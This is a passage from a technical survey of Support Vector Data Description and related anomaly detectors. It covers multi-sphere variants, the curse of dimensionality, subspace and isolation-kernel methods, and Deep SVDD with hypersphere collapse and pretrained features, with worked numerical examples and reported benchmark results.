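If the normal data form several groups, each can have its own sphere. Görnitz, Lima and colleagues, in *Support vector data descriptions and k-means clustering*, fit k spheres together by minimising

Σⱼ [Rⱼ² + (1/(νNⱼ)) Σξᵢ],

where Nⱼ is the number of points in group j and the inner sum runs over those points. Each point belongs to the sphere for which ‖xᵢ − aⱼ‖² − Rⱼ² is smallest. The algorithm, ClusterSVDD, starts from an initial grouping, which can be random. It fits an SVDD to each group, reassigns the points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

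With k = 1, this is ordinary SVDD. With ν = 1 and no kernel, every radius shrinks to zero and every centre becomes the mean of its group, which gives k-means, a standard clustering method.

Dividing the slack penalty by Nⱼ protects small groups, because at most νNⱼ of a group's Nⱼ points can fall outside its sphere. In the motor example, plain SVDD at ν = 0.05 rejected all 20 full-load recordings. With a separate sphere for each group and the same ν, at most 49 of the 980 idle recordings and one full-load recording can fall outside.

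This protection depends on finding the right groups. The user must choose k and ν in advance, and the algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, meaning a solution its own steps cannot improve. The example of 90 packed points and 10 lone ones has at least two such solutions for k = 2.

In one solution, the packed points share one sphere and the ten lone points share the other. The lone points have equal weights of 1/10, so they all lie on the boundary of their sphere, and the detector accepts them at any ν below 1. In the other solution, one lone point has a sphere to itself, and the other nine share the second sphere with the packed points. The detector rejects those nine once ν exceeds about 0.10.

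| ν | Plain SVDD | Density-weighted SVDD | Two spheres, lone points together | Two spheres, one lone point apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

(The table gives the number of lone points that each detector rejects.)

At ν = 0.12, the objective is 0.900 for the solution that keeps the lone points together and accepts all ten, and 0.877 for the solution that sets one apart and rejects nine. A lower objective is better under this method, so running the algorithm from many starting points and keeping the lowest objective would favour the second solution. Even the first solution rejects new inputs close to the lone points.

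Görnitz and colleagues tested ClusterSVDD on two data sets, one with six classes and one with seven. They treated every class as normal and added random points as outliers. ClusterSVDD had an AUROC of 1.00 throughout, while plain SVDD scored 0.97 to 0.98 on one data set and 0.93 to 0.94 on the other. However, randomly scattered outliers are fairly easy to detect. In a simulation with two normal groups and one group of anomalies, ClusterSVDD without a kernel did well with two spheres, but with more than two it tended to enclose the anomalies as well. With a Gaussian kernel, its best accuracy was similar to plain SVDD's, but it was less sensitive to the choice of ν.

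When the normal groups are already labelled, the method does not have to discover them. In *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) transform the inputs with a neural network and fit one sphere to each labelled normal class. They use the same division by group size and add a penalty for points that fall inside another class's sphere. The detector accepts an input that lies inside any of the spheres.

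They tested it on three collections of small images, treating two or three classes as normal and the rest as unfamiliar. It had the highest AUROC in 28 of 30 comparisons. Each collection has about the same number of images per class, so these tests did not include a rare normal class.

### Different widths and steeper penalties

A detector with several spheres can also use a different kernel width for each. In the previous section's example, a dense region had a gap of 1 unit where only faults occurred, and a sparse region had a gap of 4 units where normal inputs occurred. No single width handled both gaps correctly. A detector with a width of 0.5 for the sphere around the dense region and 3 for the sphere around the sparse region rejects the middle of the first gap and accepts the middle of the second. The user still has to choose both widths and know that the wide gap contains normal inputs.

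Gautam, Balaji and colleagues (2018), in *Localized Multiple Kernel Learning for Anomaly Detection*, tried to learn such local differences for the one-class SVM. They combine several kernels into

K(x, y) = Σₘ ηₘ(x) Kₘ(x, y) ηₘ(y),

where ηₘ(x) is the influence of kernel m at position x. The user chooses the kernels and the general form of ηₘ, and the algorithm alternates between fitting the detector and adjusting ηₘ. On 25 data sets, it did significantly better than a method with a fixed mixture of kernels.

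However, this training procedure is not a reliable way to choose kernel widths. It adjusts ηₘ to minimise the one-class SVM objective, which at the solution equals −½ΣΣαᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) and therefore falls as the kernel values rise. A wider Gaussian kernel gives a higher value for every pair of different points. If the kernels differ only in width and their influences add up to 1 at each position, the objective is lowest when the widest kernel has all the influence everywhere. Selecting a narrow kernel for the dense region would therefore require a different criterion.

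Dynamic-radius SVDD uses one kernel but assigns different radii to different inputs. Chen and colleagues caution that, because the method starts from an ordinary SVDD, it is unlikely to perform well if that first fit is poor.

Rahimzadeh Arashloo's own method changes the penalty by replacing each ξᵢ in the objective with ξᵢᵖ. With p = 2, doubling a point's slack quadruples its penalty, so points left far outside incur a heavier penalty. He illustrated the effect on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Plain SVDD, which has p = 1, excluded a thinly populated patch near the middle, while versions with higher p covered more of the normal data.

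The method had the best average rank in his comparison, 1.27 out of nine. He chose p separately for each data set, using labelled validation data that included unfamiliar examples. A steeper penalty also gives remote faulty recordings more influence over the sphere, so the right steepness is hard to choose without such labels.

### Rare or faulty?

Suppose two factories each supply the same 100 measurements, with 90 packed together and 10 scattered. The scattered 10 come from a motor running under unusual but acceptable loads in the first factory, and from a loose sensor in the second. Any method that uses only the measurements will produce the same detector for both. If the detector accepts measurements like the scattered 10, it will miss faults in the second factory, and if it rejects them, it will raise false alarms in the first.

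More unlabelled data would not settle the matter. It could turn the ten scattered points into a cluster, but a sensor that keeps failing in the same way also produces a cluster, and density-weighted SVDD accepted clustered noise. Hussein and Anwar describe another method, which weights each point by a statistical measure of how outlying it is. They explain that points with less weight may be mistakes, records of unusual circumstances or members of a different population. An engineer would probably want to discard the mistakes but keep at least some of the unusual circumstances.

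In *LOSDD*, Boiar, Liebig and Schubert (2022) acknowledge the same limit in their method for cleaning training data. They observed that outliers in the training set often become support vectors, so the detector accepts them, and that neighbouring outliers can hide one another. Their method therefore tests each support vector against a model trained without it, removes the most outlying points and repeats. In the example, each lone point would score 0 against a model trained on the other 99, so the method would remove them first. Boiar and colleagues say that an unsupervised method cannot distinguish harmful anomalies from objects that are "unusual but normal", and can only suggest candidates for further analysis.

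In *Active and Semi-supervised Data Domain Description*, Görnitz, Kloft and Brefeld objected that plain SVDD leaves expert knowledge unused, and reformulated it to learn from both labelled and unlabelled examples. In the two factories, an engineer could first check the maintenance log for the ten lone recordings. If they are normal, they can form a labelled group with their own sphere and kernel width. If they came from the loose sensor, the engineer can delete them or use them as known outliers.

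## What happens as the number of features grows

Plain SVDD and the modified versions in the previous section all rely on distances between points. With many features, most pairs of points can be almost equally far apart, so distances do little to distinguish novel points from normal ones. Whether this happens depends more on what the features measure than on how many there are.

### Distances become more alike

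Suppose the features are independent and each has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The squared difference between two points in one feature then has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. The squared distance over m features is the sum of m such terms, so it has a mean of 2m and a variance of 8m, as Evangelista, Embrechts and Szymanski calculated in *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality in Kernels and Novelty Detection*. Its standard deviation is √(8m), or √(2/m) times the mean.

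The table shows this relative spread and the kernel values for pairs one standard deviation closer together or farther apart than average. The kernel width s is √m, the software default for standardised features.

| Features m | Mean squared distance | Relative spread | Kernel value, closer pair | Kernel value, farther pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 20 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.06 |
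| 100 | 200 | 14% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 4% | 0.15 | 0.12 |

This narrowing is called distance concentration. With 1,000 features, every pair of points has nearly the same kernel value.

### Why new normal points fall outside

When all pairs are equally similar, SVDD rejects every new normal point at any kernel width, as an earlier section showed. Training points score slightly higher only because each one's score includes a comparison with itself. Changing ν does not help, because the equal weights of 1/N are below the cap for any ν under 1.

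Real distances still vary a little, so some new points fall inside the boundary. With a very wide kernel, SVDD is close to a plain sphere around the mean of the training data. The average squared distance from that mean is m(1 − 1/N) for a training point, because the point has pulled the mean towards itself, and m(1 + 1/N) for a new point. The gap between these averages is 2m/N, and the squared distances have a standard deviation of about √(2m). The gap equals this standard deviation when m = N²/2.

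For 50 training points, the limit is 1,250 features. An approximate calculation puts the strict sphere's false alarm rate at about 58% with 312 features, 82% with 1,250 and 98% with 5,000. A narrower kernel has the same problem with fewer features. At the software's default width, the rate reaches 82% at about 120 features. More data help a great deal, because the limit grows with the square of the number of training points. With 1,000 training points and a very wide kernel, it is 500,000 features.

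A similar asymmetry appears in ordinary two-class support vector machines. *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) studies them as the number of features grows and the number of training points stays fixed. In the limit, feature noise adds a fixed amount to the inner product of a point with itself and nothing to the inner product of two different points.

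An engineer can correct the false alarm rate by setting aside some normal recordings, scoring them after training and choosing the threshold that accepts, say, 95% of them. This does not change how the scores rank the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same and the detector is no better at distinguishing novel inputs from normal ones.

### Two informative features and up to 998 useless ones

Evangelista and colleagues tested how irrelevant features affect this ranking. They generated two classes whose means differed by 2 in each of the first two features. The other features were standard normal noise in both classes. They trained a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel, in a form equivalent to SVDD. They chose the kernel width so that the average kernel value over pairs of different points was between 0.4 and 0.6.

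| Features | AUROC in the experiment | AUROC by calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 250 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The last column is not part of their experiment. It comes from a simple approximation in which the detector ranks inputs by their squared distance from the mean of the normal class. For a normal input, this distance has a mean of m and a variance of 2m. An unfamiliar input is shifted by 2 in two features, which adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the mean and 32 to the variance. The difference between the two distances therefore has a mean of 8 and a variance of 4m + 32. Treating it as normally distributed gives

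AUROC ≈ Φ(8/√(4m + 32)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The results differ from the experiment by about 0.03 at most, so noise in the distances is enough to explain the decline. The two informative features contribute the same 8 units however many others there are, but each useless feature adds to the variance.

Every feature in the normal class has the same variance and is independent of the others, so no method could have found the two informative features, those in which unfamiliar inputs will differ, from the normal data alone.

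A few known faults would help identify the informative features. Evangelista and colleagues discuss the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 100 normal examples and 20 faults, the gap must exceed 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level. The true gap in each informative feature is 0.68, so the test would probably find both. It would also keep about 50 of the 998 useless features, and by the formula above the AUROC would rise only from 0.55 to about 0.70. A stricter test at the 0.1% level, which requires a gap of 0.48, would keep about one useless feature and give an AUROC of about 0.89. As with other uses of known faults, this helps only if future faults affect the same features.

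Smaller amounts of noise do less damage. ADBench, a benchmark of anomaly detectors, has a test that adds useless features to real data, up to 50% of the original number. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) reports that unsupervised detectors can lose up to about 10% of their AUROC at 50%. This fits the calculation fairly well, since increasing the number of features by half without adding signal lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.85 when the signal is small compared with the noise.

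### When more features help

If an unfamiliar input has a total squared shift of Δ, the formula becomes Φ(Δ/√(4m + 4Δ)). The AUROC improves with more features if Δ grows faster than √m. For example, if unfamiliar inputs differ from normal ones by half a standard deviation in every feature, the AUROC is 0.64 with 10 features, 0.87 with 100 and more than 0.99 with 1,000. Distances are just as concentrated as before, but the small differences add up faster than the noise grows.

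Tax's recordings of the water pump seem to have been closer to this case. SVDD's miss rate, averaged over false alarm rates from 5% to 50%, fell from 34% with 3 features to 11% with 64. Random guessing would give about 73%. Tax reported the two SVDD results as integrated errors of 15.5 and 4.9, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 45 (the worst possible). Each feature measured vibration in one frequency band, and a fault such as a failed bearing probably affects many bands.

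A single Gaussian did slightly better than SVDD, with an error of 4.5. The Parzen estimator's error stayed at 45 with 5 or more features. Its bumps were probably so narrow that new normal recordings scored close to zero, as the faulty ones did.

Liu and Fokoué (2015) report in *Random Subspace Learning Approach to High-Dimensional Outliers Detection* that PCOut, an outlier detector based on principal components, found 99% of simulated outliers among 2,000 points with 2,000 features. It found fewer than half when the same number of points had 50 features.

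Small harmless changes add up, just as small signs of a fault do. If a plain sphere has a false alarm rate of 5% and every feature then drifts by a fifth of a standard deviation, the rate rises to about 6% with 10 features and about 36% with 2,000. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) describes this problem in data from computer systems with thousands of measurements at each moment. The test data gradually drifted out of the region learned in training, and no fixed threshold could easily separate the anomalies from the shifted normal data.

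Having many features can make a detector rate anomalies as more normal than normal inputs. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* includes results for Isolet, a collection of spoken letters with 617 features. The one-class SVM had an AUROC of 0.93 when the smaller class, with 600 recordings, was treated as normal, but 0.22, far below chance, when the larger class of 7,197 was.

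A likely reason is that the smaller class is more uniform and lies within the range of the larger one. Suppose two classes have the same mean, but the unfamiliar class has 10% less variance in every feature. Unfamiliar inputs then tend to be closer to the centre than normal ones. The effect is small with 10 independent features, where the AUROC is about 0.43, but with 617 the AUROC falls to about 0.10. Because distances concentrate as features are added, distance from the centre separates the two classes well, but SVDD treats only large distances as suspicious.

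### Counting directions instead of features

The calculations so far assume independent features with equal variances, but real features are often correlated. When a pump speeds up, for example, its vibrations change in many frequency bands at once, so a spectrum with 64 features may vary mainly in a few directions.

For normally distributed data with variances v₁, ..., v_m along perpendicular directions, the relative spread of squared distances is √(2/m*), where

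m* = (Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ².

If all the variances are equal, m* equals m. If one direction has half the total variance and the other 999 share the rest equally, m* is about 4. Squared distances then vary as much, relative to their mean, as they would with four independent features. The condition for the sample-size problem also becomes m* > N²/2. With 50 training points that threshold is 1,250, so an m* of 4 is far below it even though the data have 1,000 features.

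Nakayama's paper describes the same distinction. If no direction has a substantial share of the variance, the points approach the corners of a regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, with all pairs equally far apart. If a few directions dominate, as they often do in gene expression data, the distances stay random however many features there are.

More varied distances are not necessarily more useful. Nakayama proved that a dominant direction can increase the errors of a two-class support vector machine even if the classes do not differ in that direction. Variation along that direction acts as a large source of noise.

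The data may also lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. Their intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions needed to describe them locally. Ting and Zhu (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, estimated it for several real data sets and found median values below 25, even for one with 3.2 million features. Low intrinsic dimension helps explain why distance-based methods often work better in practice than the theory for independent features suggests.

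The number of features alone is a poor guide to whether SVDD will work, because that depends on how much each feature adds to the difference between normal and unfamiliar inputs, how many training points there are, and how many directions the normal data really vary in.

### Principal components and rescaling

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original features with new ones that follow the directions of greatest variance, and usually keeps only the first few. Using fewer features helped in Tax and Duin's texture experiment, but unfamiliar inputs do not always differ from normal data in the directions where normal data vary most.

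Suppose the normal data have a variance of 100 in one direction, because the motor runs at many speeds, and a variance of 1 in nine others. A fault shifts the data by 5 units in one of the nine. Calculation gives these results:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain sphere on all ten directions | About 0.62 |
| Plain sphere on the first principal component | 0.50 |
| Plain sphere after scaling every direction to a variance of 1 | About 0.98 |

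Keeping only the first component discards all information about the fault. Rescaling works because it measures each shift relative to the normal variation in that direction. A Gaussian density model does the same, which may be why it performed so well on the pump data.

Rescaling needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix. When there are fewer training points than features, the estimate has no inverse, and some directions appear to have no variance. *DOD* (2025) describes how classical outlier detectors then break down, and proposes comparing points by their distances to other points. Nakayama removes dominant directions that do not help to separate the classes, which works if the number of training points grows with the number of features. He proved that if the number of training points is fixed, no method that projects the data onto fewer directions can bring the error rate to zero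 in his setting.

PCA does not remove useless features either. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) points out that each new feature is calculated from all the original ones, so the user still has to measure and keep them all. Selecting some of the original features avoids this, but requires a criterion for choosing them.

### Fitting the directions and the sphere together

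Subspace SVDD, introduced in *Subspace Support Vector Data Description* (2018), chooses the directions during training. It multiplies each point by a matrix Q to reduce the original features to a smaller number d. The algorithm fits an ordinary SVDD to the reduced points, adjusts Q to reduce the weighted variance of the support vectors, and repeats. After each adjustment, it makes the rows of Q perpendicular and, in later versions, resets their lengths to 1. Without such a constraint, the algorithm could shrink the sphere by making Q smaller.

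The method therefore looks for directions in which the outermost normal points vary little. In *Graph-Embedded Subspace Support Vector Data Description* (2021), Sohrab, Iosifidis and colleagues acknowledge that these directions may carry little useful information, since PCA would discard them. An ellipsoidal version also accounts for how the data vary within the reduced space. The researchers compared the methods by G-mean, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

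| Data set | Features | Kernel | Plain SVDD | Subspace SVDD | Ellipsoidal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere (radar) | 34 | None | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 34 | Gaussian | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Sonar | 60 | None | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Sonar | 60 | Gaussian | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | None | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The gains on Ionosphere are large, especially for the ellipsoidal version. On MNIST, which has by far the most features, neither version beat plain SVDD. The best variant without a kernel, which also used each point's nearest neighbours, reached only 0.53. Sohrab and colleagues chose the settings, including d, using labelled outliers, so a user with only normal data may get worse results.

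In *Newton Method-based Subspace Support Vector Data Description*, Sohrab, Laakom and Gabbouj (2023) replaced the gradient steps used to adjust Q with Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the objective. The Newton version did better than the gradient version in most cases. Their six data sets had between 4 and 60 features, so the improvement is in the optimisation more than in handling very many features.

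### Combining detectors trained on different features

Another approach is to divide the features into groups, train a detector on each group and combine the scores. Suppose 30 features include the two informative ones from the earlier experiment. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.74 for a single detector using all 30. If the features are divided into three groups of ten and both informative ones fall into the same group, the detector for that group has an AUROC of 0.83. The user doesn't know which group that is, but can judge each input by its most unusual score from any group, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78. Adding the squared distances from the three groups would give 0.74 again.

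Evangelista and colleagues tried several ways of combining three detectors on two real data sets, Ionosphere and SEA. SEA records computer use and includes intruders posing as legitimate users. High scores meant that an input looked normal.

| Method | SEA, 26 features | Ionosphere, 34 features |
|---|---|---|
| One detector with all features | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0.90 | 0.96 |
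| Product of the scores | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Highest of the three scores | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Algebraic sum of the scores | 0.89 | 0.69 |

All four rules helped on SEA, but on Ionosphere only taking the lowest score did, and the other three did much worse than a single detector. Under the lowest-score rule, a low score from any one group of features is enough to flag a point as novel. Dividing the features can also separate two features that are informative only in combination, such as speed and vibration when a fault causes too much vibration for the speed.

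Liu and Fokoué also used random groups of features, but they looked for groups in which the data were tightly clustered, estimated the mean and covariance from those groups, and then searched for outliers. Working with few features at a time keeps the covariance matrix invertible even if the full data set has more features than points.

### Other distances and kernels

Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so using a different power might reduce concentration. A fractional distance adds up |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ with p between 0 and 1, then raises the total to the power 1/p. Earlier researchers had hoped that a small enough p would keep distances varied.

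In *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025), Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues proved that this fails for a broad class of data with independent, identically distributed features. For points spread evenly through a cube centred on the origin, the probability that a point's length exceeds its typical value by 20% is at most 2.3% with 200 features and at most about 6 in a billion with 1,000. These bounds hold for every p.

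A small p can still help in some cases, such as for some distributions with many values very close to zero. Tyukin and colleagues also showed that a tiny change in the data's distribution can sometimes prevent concentration, so how engineers encode their data may matter more than the choice of p. In a simulation by Ting and Zhu, fractional distances delayed the problem up to about 1,000 features but did not prevent it beyond that.

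Ting and Zhu propose using the isolation kernel instead. To build it, they draw a small random sample of ψ training points and divide the space into ψ cells, each containing everything closest to one of the sampled points. They do this t times, with a new sample each time. The kernel value for two inputs is the share of the t divisions in which both fall into the same cell.

As distances concentrate, a Gaussian kernel shrinks the differences between inputs, whereas the isolation kernel depends only on which sampled point is nearest, however small the margin. Ting and Zhu proved that two randomly drawn inputs share a cell in every division with probability at most 1/ψᵗ, regardless of the number of features. They also proved that kernels such as the Gaussian become unable to distinguish two such inputs as the number of features grows without limit.

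They tested the isolation kernel on search, clustering, visualisation and ordinary classification with labelled classes. The largest gain in classification was on artificial data with 10,000 features, where each class varied in a different half of the features. A support vector machine was 100% accurate with the isolation kernel and 62% accurate with the Gaussian kernel. On News20, which has 1.36 million features, it was 92% accurate with the isolation kernel and 84% with the Gaussian. On MNIST, the Gaussian kernel was slightly better, at 98% to 96%. Both kernels reached 100% on a second artificial data set with 10,000 features, where the two classes were far apart.

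None of these tests used SVDD, although Ting and Zhu cite earlier work in which the isolation kernel outperformed the Gaussian kernel in another type of anomaly detector. The isolation kernel could also help with uneven density, because two points a given distance apart get a higher kernel value in a sparse region than in a dense one, much as if the kernel were wider in the sparse region.

The isolation kernel can distinguish two inputs without showing which is unfamiliar, however. Its cells still depend on distances calculated from all the features. If 998 of 1,000 features are noise, they largely determine which sampled point is nearest, so the kernel cannot be expected to recover the signal in the other two.

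## Learning the features with a neural network

All the methods so far take their features as given, which is a serious limit for images. In their review, Ruff and colleagues distinguish low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet, from semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. A white cat can be closer to a dog than to other cats when images are compared pixel by pixel, so detecting the dog requires features such as whiskers and slit pupils.

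Deep SVDD, which appeared earlier in the face experiments, tries to learn such features from the normal data. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Deep One-Class Classification* as a version of SVDD that replaces the kernel with a neural network.

### Two training objectives

Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that the network outputs for an input x, and let c be the fixed centre. The soft-boundary version of Deep SVDD chooses the network's weights and the radius R to minimise

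R² + (1/(νN)) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²) + weight decay.

The middle term is the slack penalty of ordinary SVDD, with C = 1/(νN). Weight decay is a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

The one-class version drops the radius and minimises the average squared distance from the centre:

(1/N) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + weight decay.

This version suits training data with few anomalies, because every point influences the network, however remote it is.

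Both versions score a new input z by ‖φ(z) − c‖². The soft-boundary version rejects z if the score is above R², while the one-class version needs a separate threshold. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) calculates this threshold from a second training set, to give the desired false alarm rate.

For a given network, the best radius is the smallest one that leaves at most νN training points outside, the same limit as in ordinary SVDD. *Time-domain anomalies in solar and stellar flares* (2026) applies Deep SVDD to records of brightness over time. It sets ν to 0.1 and the radius to the matching percentile of the distances.

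Ruff and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the normal images and used its compressing half as the starting network. They then passed training data through this network once, fixed c at the mean of the outputs, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent on small batches. For the soft-boundary version, they recalculated R after every five passes through the data.

Kernel SVDD finds the centre of the data under a fixed mapping. Deep SVDD instead fixes the centre in advance and trains a neural network to learn the mapping. This makes training on large data sets much faster, because training time grows in proportion to the number of batches, rather than at least with the square of the number of points as in kernel methods. To check a new input, Deep SVDD runs the network once, regardless of the size of the training set, while kernel SVDD compares the input with every support vector.

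However, training is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution. Gradient descent finds only a local minimum, which depends on the random starting weights. When Ruff and colleagues trained the one-class version ten times on photographs of aeroplanes, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.04.

### Collapse

Both objectives have a useless solution in which the network outputs c for every input, normal or not. All the distances are then zero, and so is the loss, apart from weight decay. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and identify three things that allow it: bias terms, a trainable centre and bounded activation functions.

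A network with one weight shows how this happens. Suppose the normal data are 4, 5 and 6, the centre is 1, and the network computes φ(x) = wx + b, where b is a bias term. With w = 0 and b = 1, the output is 1 for every input, so the loss is zero.

Without the bias term, the best weight is 15/77, or about 0.195. The three outputs are then 0.78, 0.97 and 1.17, and the highest normal score is 0.05. An input of 10 scores 0.90, so the detector can flag it as unusual. In a deeper network, one hidden layer with a bias is enough for collapse. If that layer's weights are zero, its output is the same for every input, and the later layers can turn that constant into c. Deep SVDD therefore removes the bias terms from every layer.

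If gradient descent can also move the centre c, setting c and all the weights w to zero gives zero loss, even in a network without bias terms. Fixing c at 0 allows the same solution, so c must be fixed at a point that the network does not output when all its weights are zero.

Each unit applies an activation function to its weighted sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), never exceeds 1. With a weight of 5, its output is within a hundred-millionth of 1 for the inputs 4, 5, 6 and 10. The next layer can use this nearly constant output as a bias. The common alternative, max(0, t), has no upper bound. Its lower bound of 0 is harmless because later layers without biases cannot turn 0 into a non-zero centre.

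Some other layers can bring a bias back. For example, batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network and usually adds a learned offset, which acts as a bias. *Time-domain anomalies in solar and stellar flares* removes these layers from its network.

These restrictions do not guarantee a useful network. Subtracting the mean from the example data gives inputs of −1, 0 and 1. The best weight without a bias is then 0, so every input gets the same score. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020) point out in *PANDA* that the restrictions also rule out many existing networks that a user might want to start from.

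### Preventing collapse during training

In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) kept the bias terms and instead added a penalty to the loss, trying two different kinds.

The first injects noise by making an extra layer predict several random yes-or-no labels for each image, with new labels at every step. The errors push the outputs in varying directions, which makes it harder for them to collapse to one point. However, a collapsed network can still reach the lowest expected loss on random labels, ln 2 (about 0.69) per label, by always giving a probability of one half, so the noise does not rule out collapse.

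The second penalty is max(0, d − V), where V is the variance of the outputs within a batch. A collapsed network has V = 0 and incurs the full penalty d. Chong and colleagues started d at 0.1 and divided it by ten every three passes through the data, so the protection soon became very weak. A small constant d prevented collapse but could severely hinder learning.

Standard Deep SVDD and both modified versions collapsed at high learning rates, meaning large gradient steps. At a low rate, the noise penalty raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.913 on photographs with random strokes drawn over them, while the variance penalty gave 0.860.

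DROCC (Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) prevents collapse by creating artificial outliers close to the normal data. For each training point, it searches at a distance between r and γr for the input that the network most confidently classifies as normal, then trains the network to label that input an outlier. A network with a constant output cannot give the training point and the outlier different labels, so collapse no longer gives a low loss.

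This works if inputs at a distance r from the training data are abnormal. Goyal and colleagues assume that the training set samples the normal data well. In a sparse region, many normal inputs may be farther than r from every training point, and DROCC would then train the network to reject them.

### The 2018 results

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They treated each class in turn as normal, trained on about 5,000 or 6,000 of its images, and used the other nine classes as unfamiliar inputs. Averaging their AUROCs over the ten classes gives:

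| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVDD | 0.913 | 0.648 |
| Parzen density estimate | 0.869 | 0.649 |
| Autoencoder | 0.897 | 0.594 |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 0.935 | 0.633 |
| One-class Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.648 |

Deep SVDD improved on kernel SVDD for most digits, especially fives, where the AUROC rose from 0.771 to 0.885. On CIFAR-10 the two performed equally well on average. Kernel SVDD had a small advantage in the comparison because Ruff and colleagues used some labelled test images to choose its kernel width.

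Kernel SVDD did better than Deep SVDD on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues suggest that a network of small local filters is less suited to these photographs because they have a strong overall colour or layout, such as a street below and sky above. Both methods were close to chance on birds.

In a third test, they trained on 780 photographs of stop signs and tried to detect signs that an attacker had subtly altered to fool a classifier. One-class Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.675 for kernel SVDD, but the test set contained only 20 altered signs.

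DROCC later raised the CIFAR-10 average to 0.742. Much larger gains came from networks trained on other data.

### Features from pretrained networks

*Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) uses a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, instead of training one on the normal data. It takes features from a layer just before the network's final classification. A new image's score is the average distance from its features to those of the most similar normal images.

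Reiss and colleagues went a step further and adjusted the pretrained network to make the normal features more compact. Gui, Wu and Fan (2021), in *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection*, kept the network fixed and trained a single linear layer on top of it. They collected these average AUROCs, including results on MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects:

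| Method | CIFAR-10 | MVTec |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.648 | 0.779 |
| Pretrained features, nearest neighbours | 0.925 | 0.865 |
| Reiss and colleagues | 0.962 | 0.865 |
| Gui and colleagues, without the linear layer | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| Gui and colleagues, with the linear layer | 0.970 | 0.899 |

The CIFAR-10 comparison favours pretrained networks because ImageNet contains many dogs, ships and trucks, so the networks have already learned to recognise objects that the test treats as unfamiliar. MVTec is a better test in this respect because its unfamiliar images show small defects in the same products. The gain from pretraining is smaller there.

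Newer networks have closed most of the remaining gap. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) compares several networks on MVTec with one normal training image per product. The AUROC was 0.961 with DINOv3 and 0.952 with DINOv2, which both learn from images alone. It was 0.790 with CLIP, which learns from images and captions, and 0.731 with an older type of network. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports an AUROC above 0.98 with nearly every pretrained network tested. Networks whose features were better for classifying ImageNet also detected anomalies better (R² = 0.91).

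Pretrained features can still miss anomalies that have little to do with recognising objects. Chong and colleagues compared a one-class SVM on fixed pretrained features with Deep SVDD, starting Deep SVDD from the same pretrained network:

| Unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images | One-class SVM, fixed features | Deep SVDD, adjusted features |
|---|---|---|
| Other classes | 0.753 | 0.679 |
| Photographs with added strokes | 0.667 | 0.857 |

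They suspect that a pooling layer, which summarises each feature over the whole image, removed some traces of their artificial anomalies. They also helped Deep SVDD by using labelled anomalies to choose which version of the network to keep.

Many sensors have no large dataset like ImageNet on which to pretrain a network. Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* that a system may have to combine strong pretrained networks for images and text with shallow, purpose-built ones for specialised sensors. An engineer with vibration recordings may therefore still have to learn features from the normal data or design them by hand.

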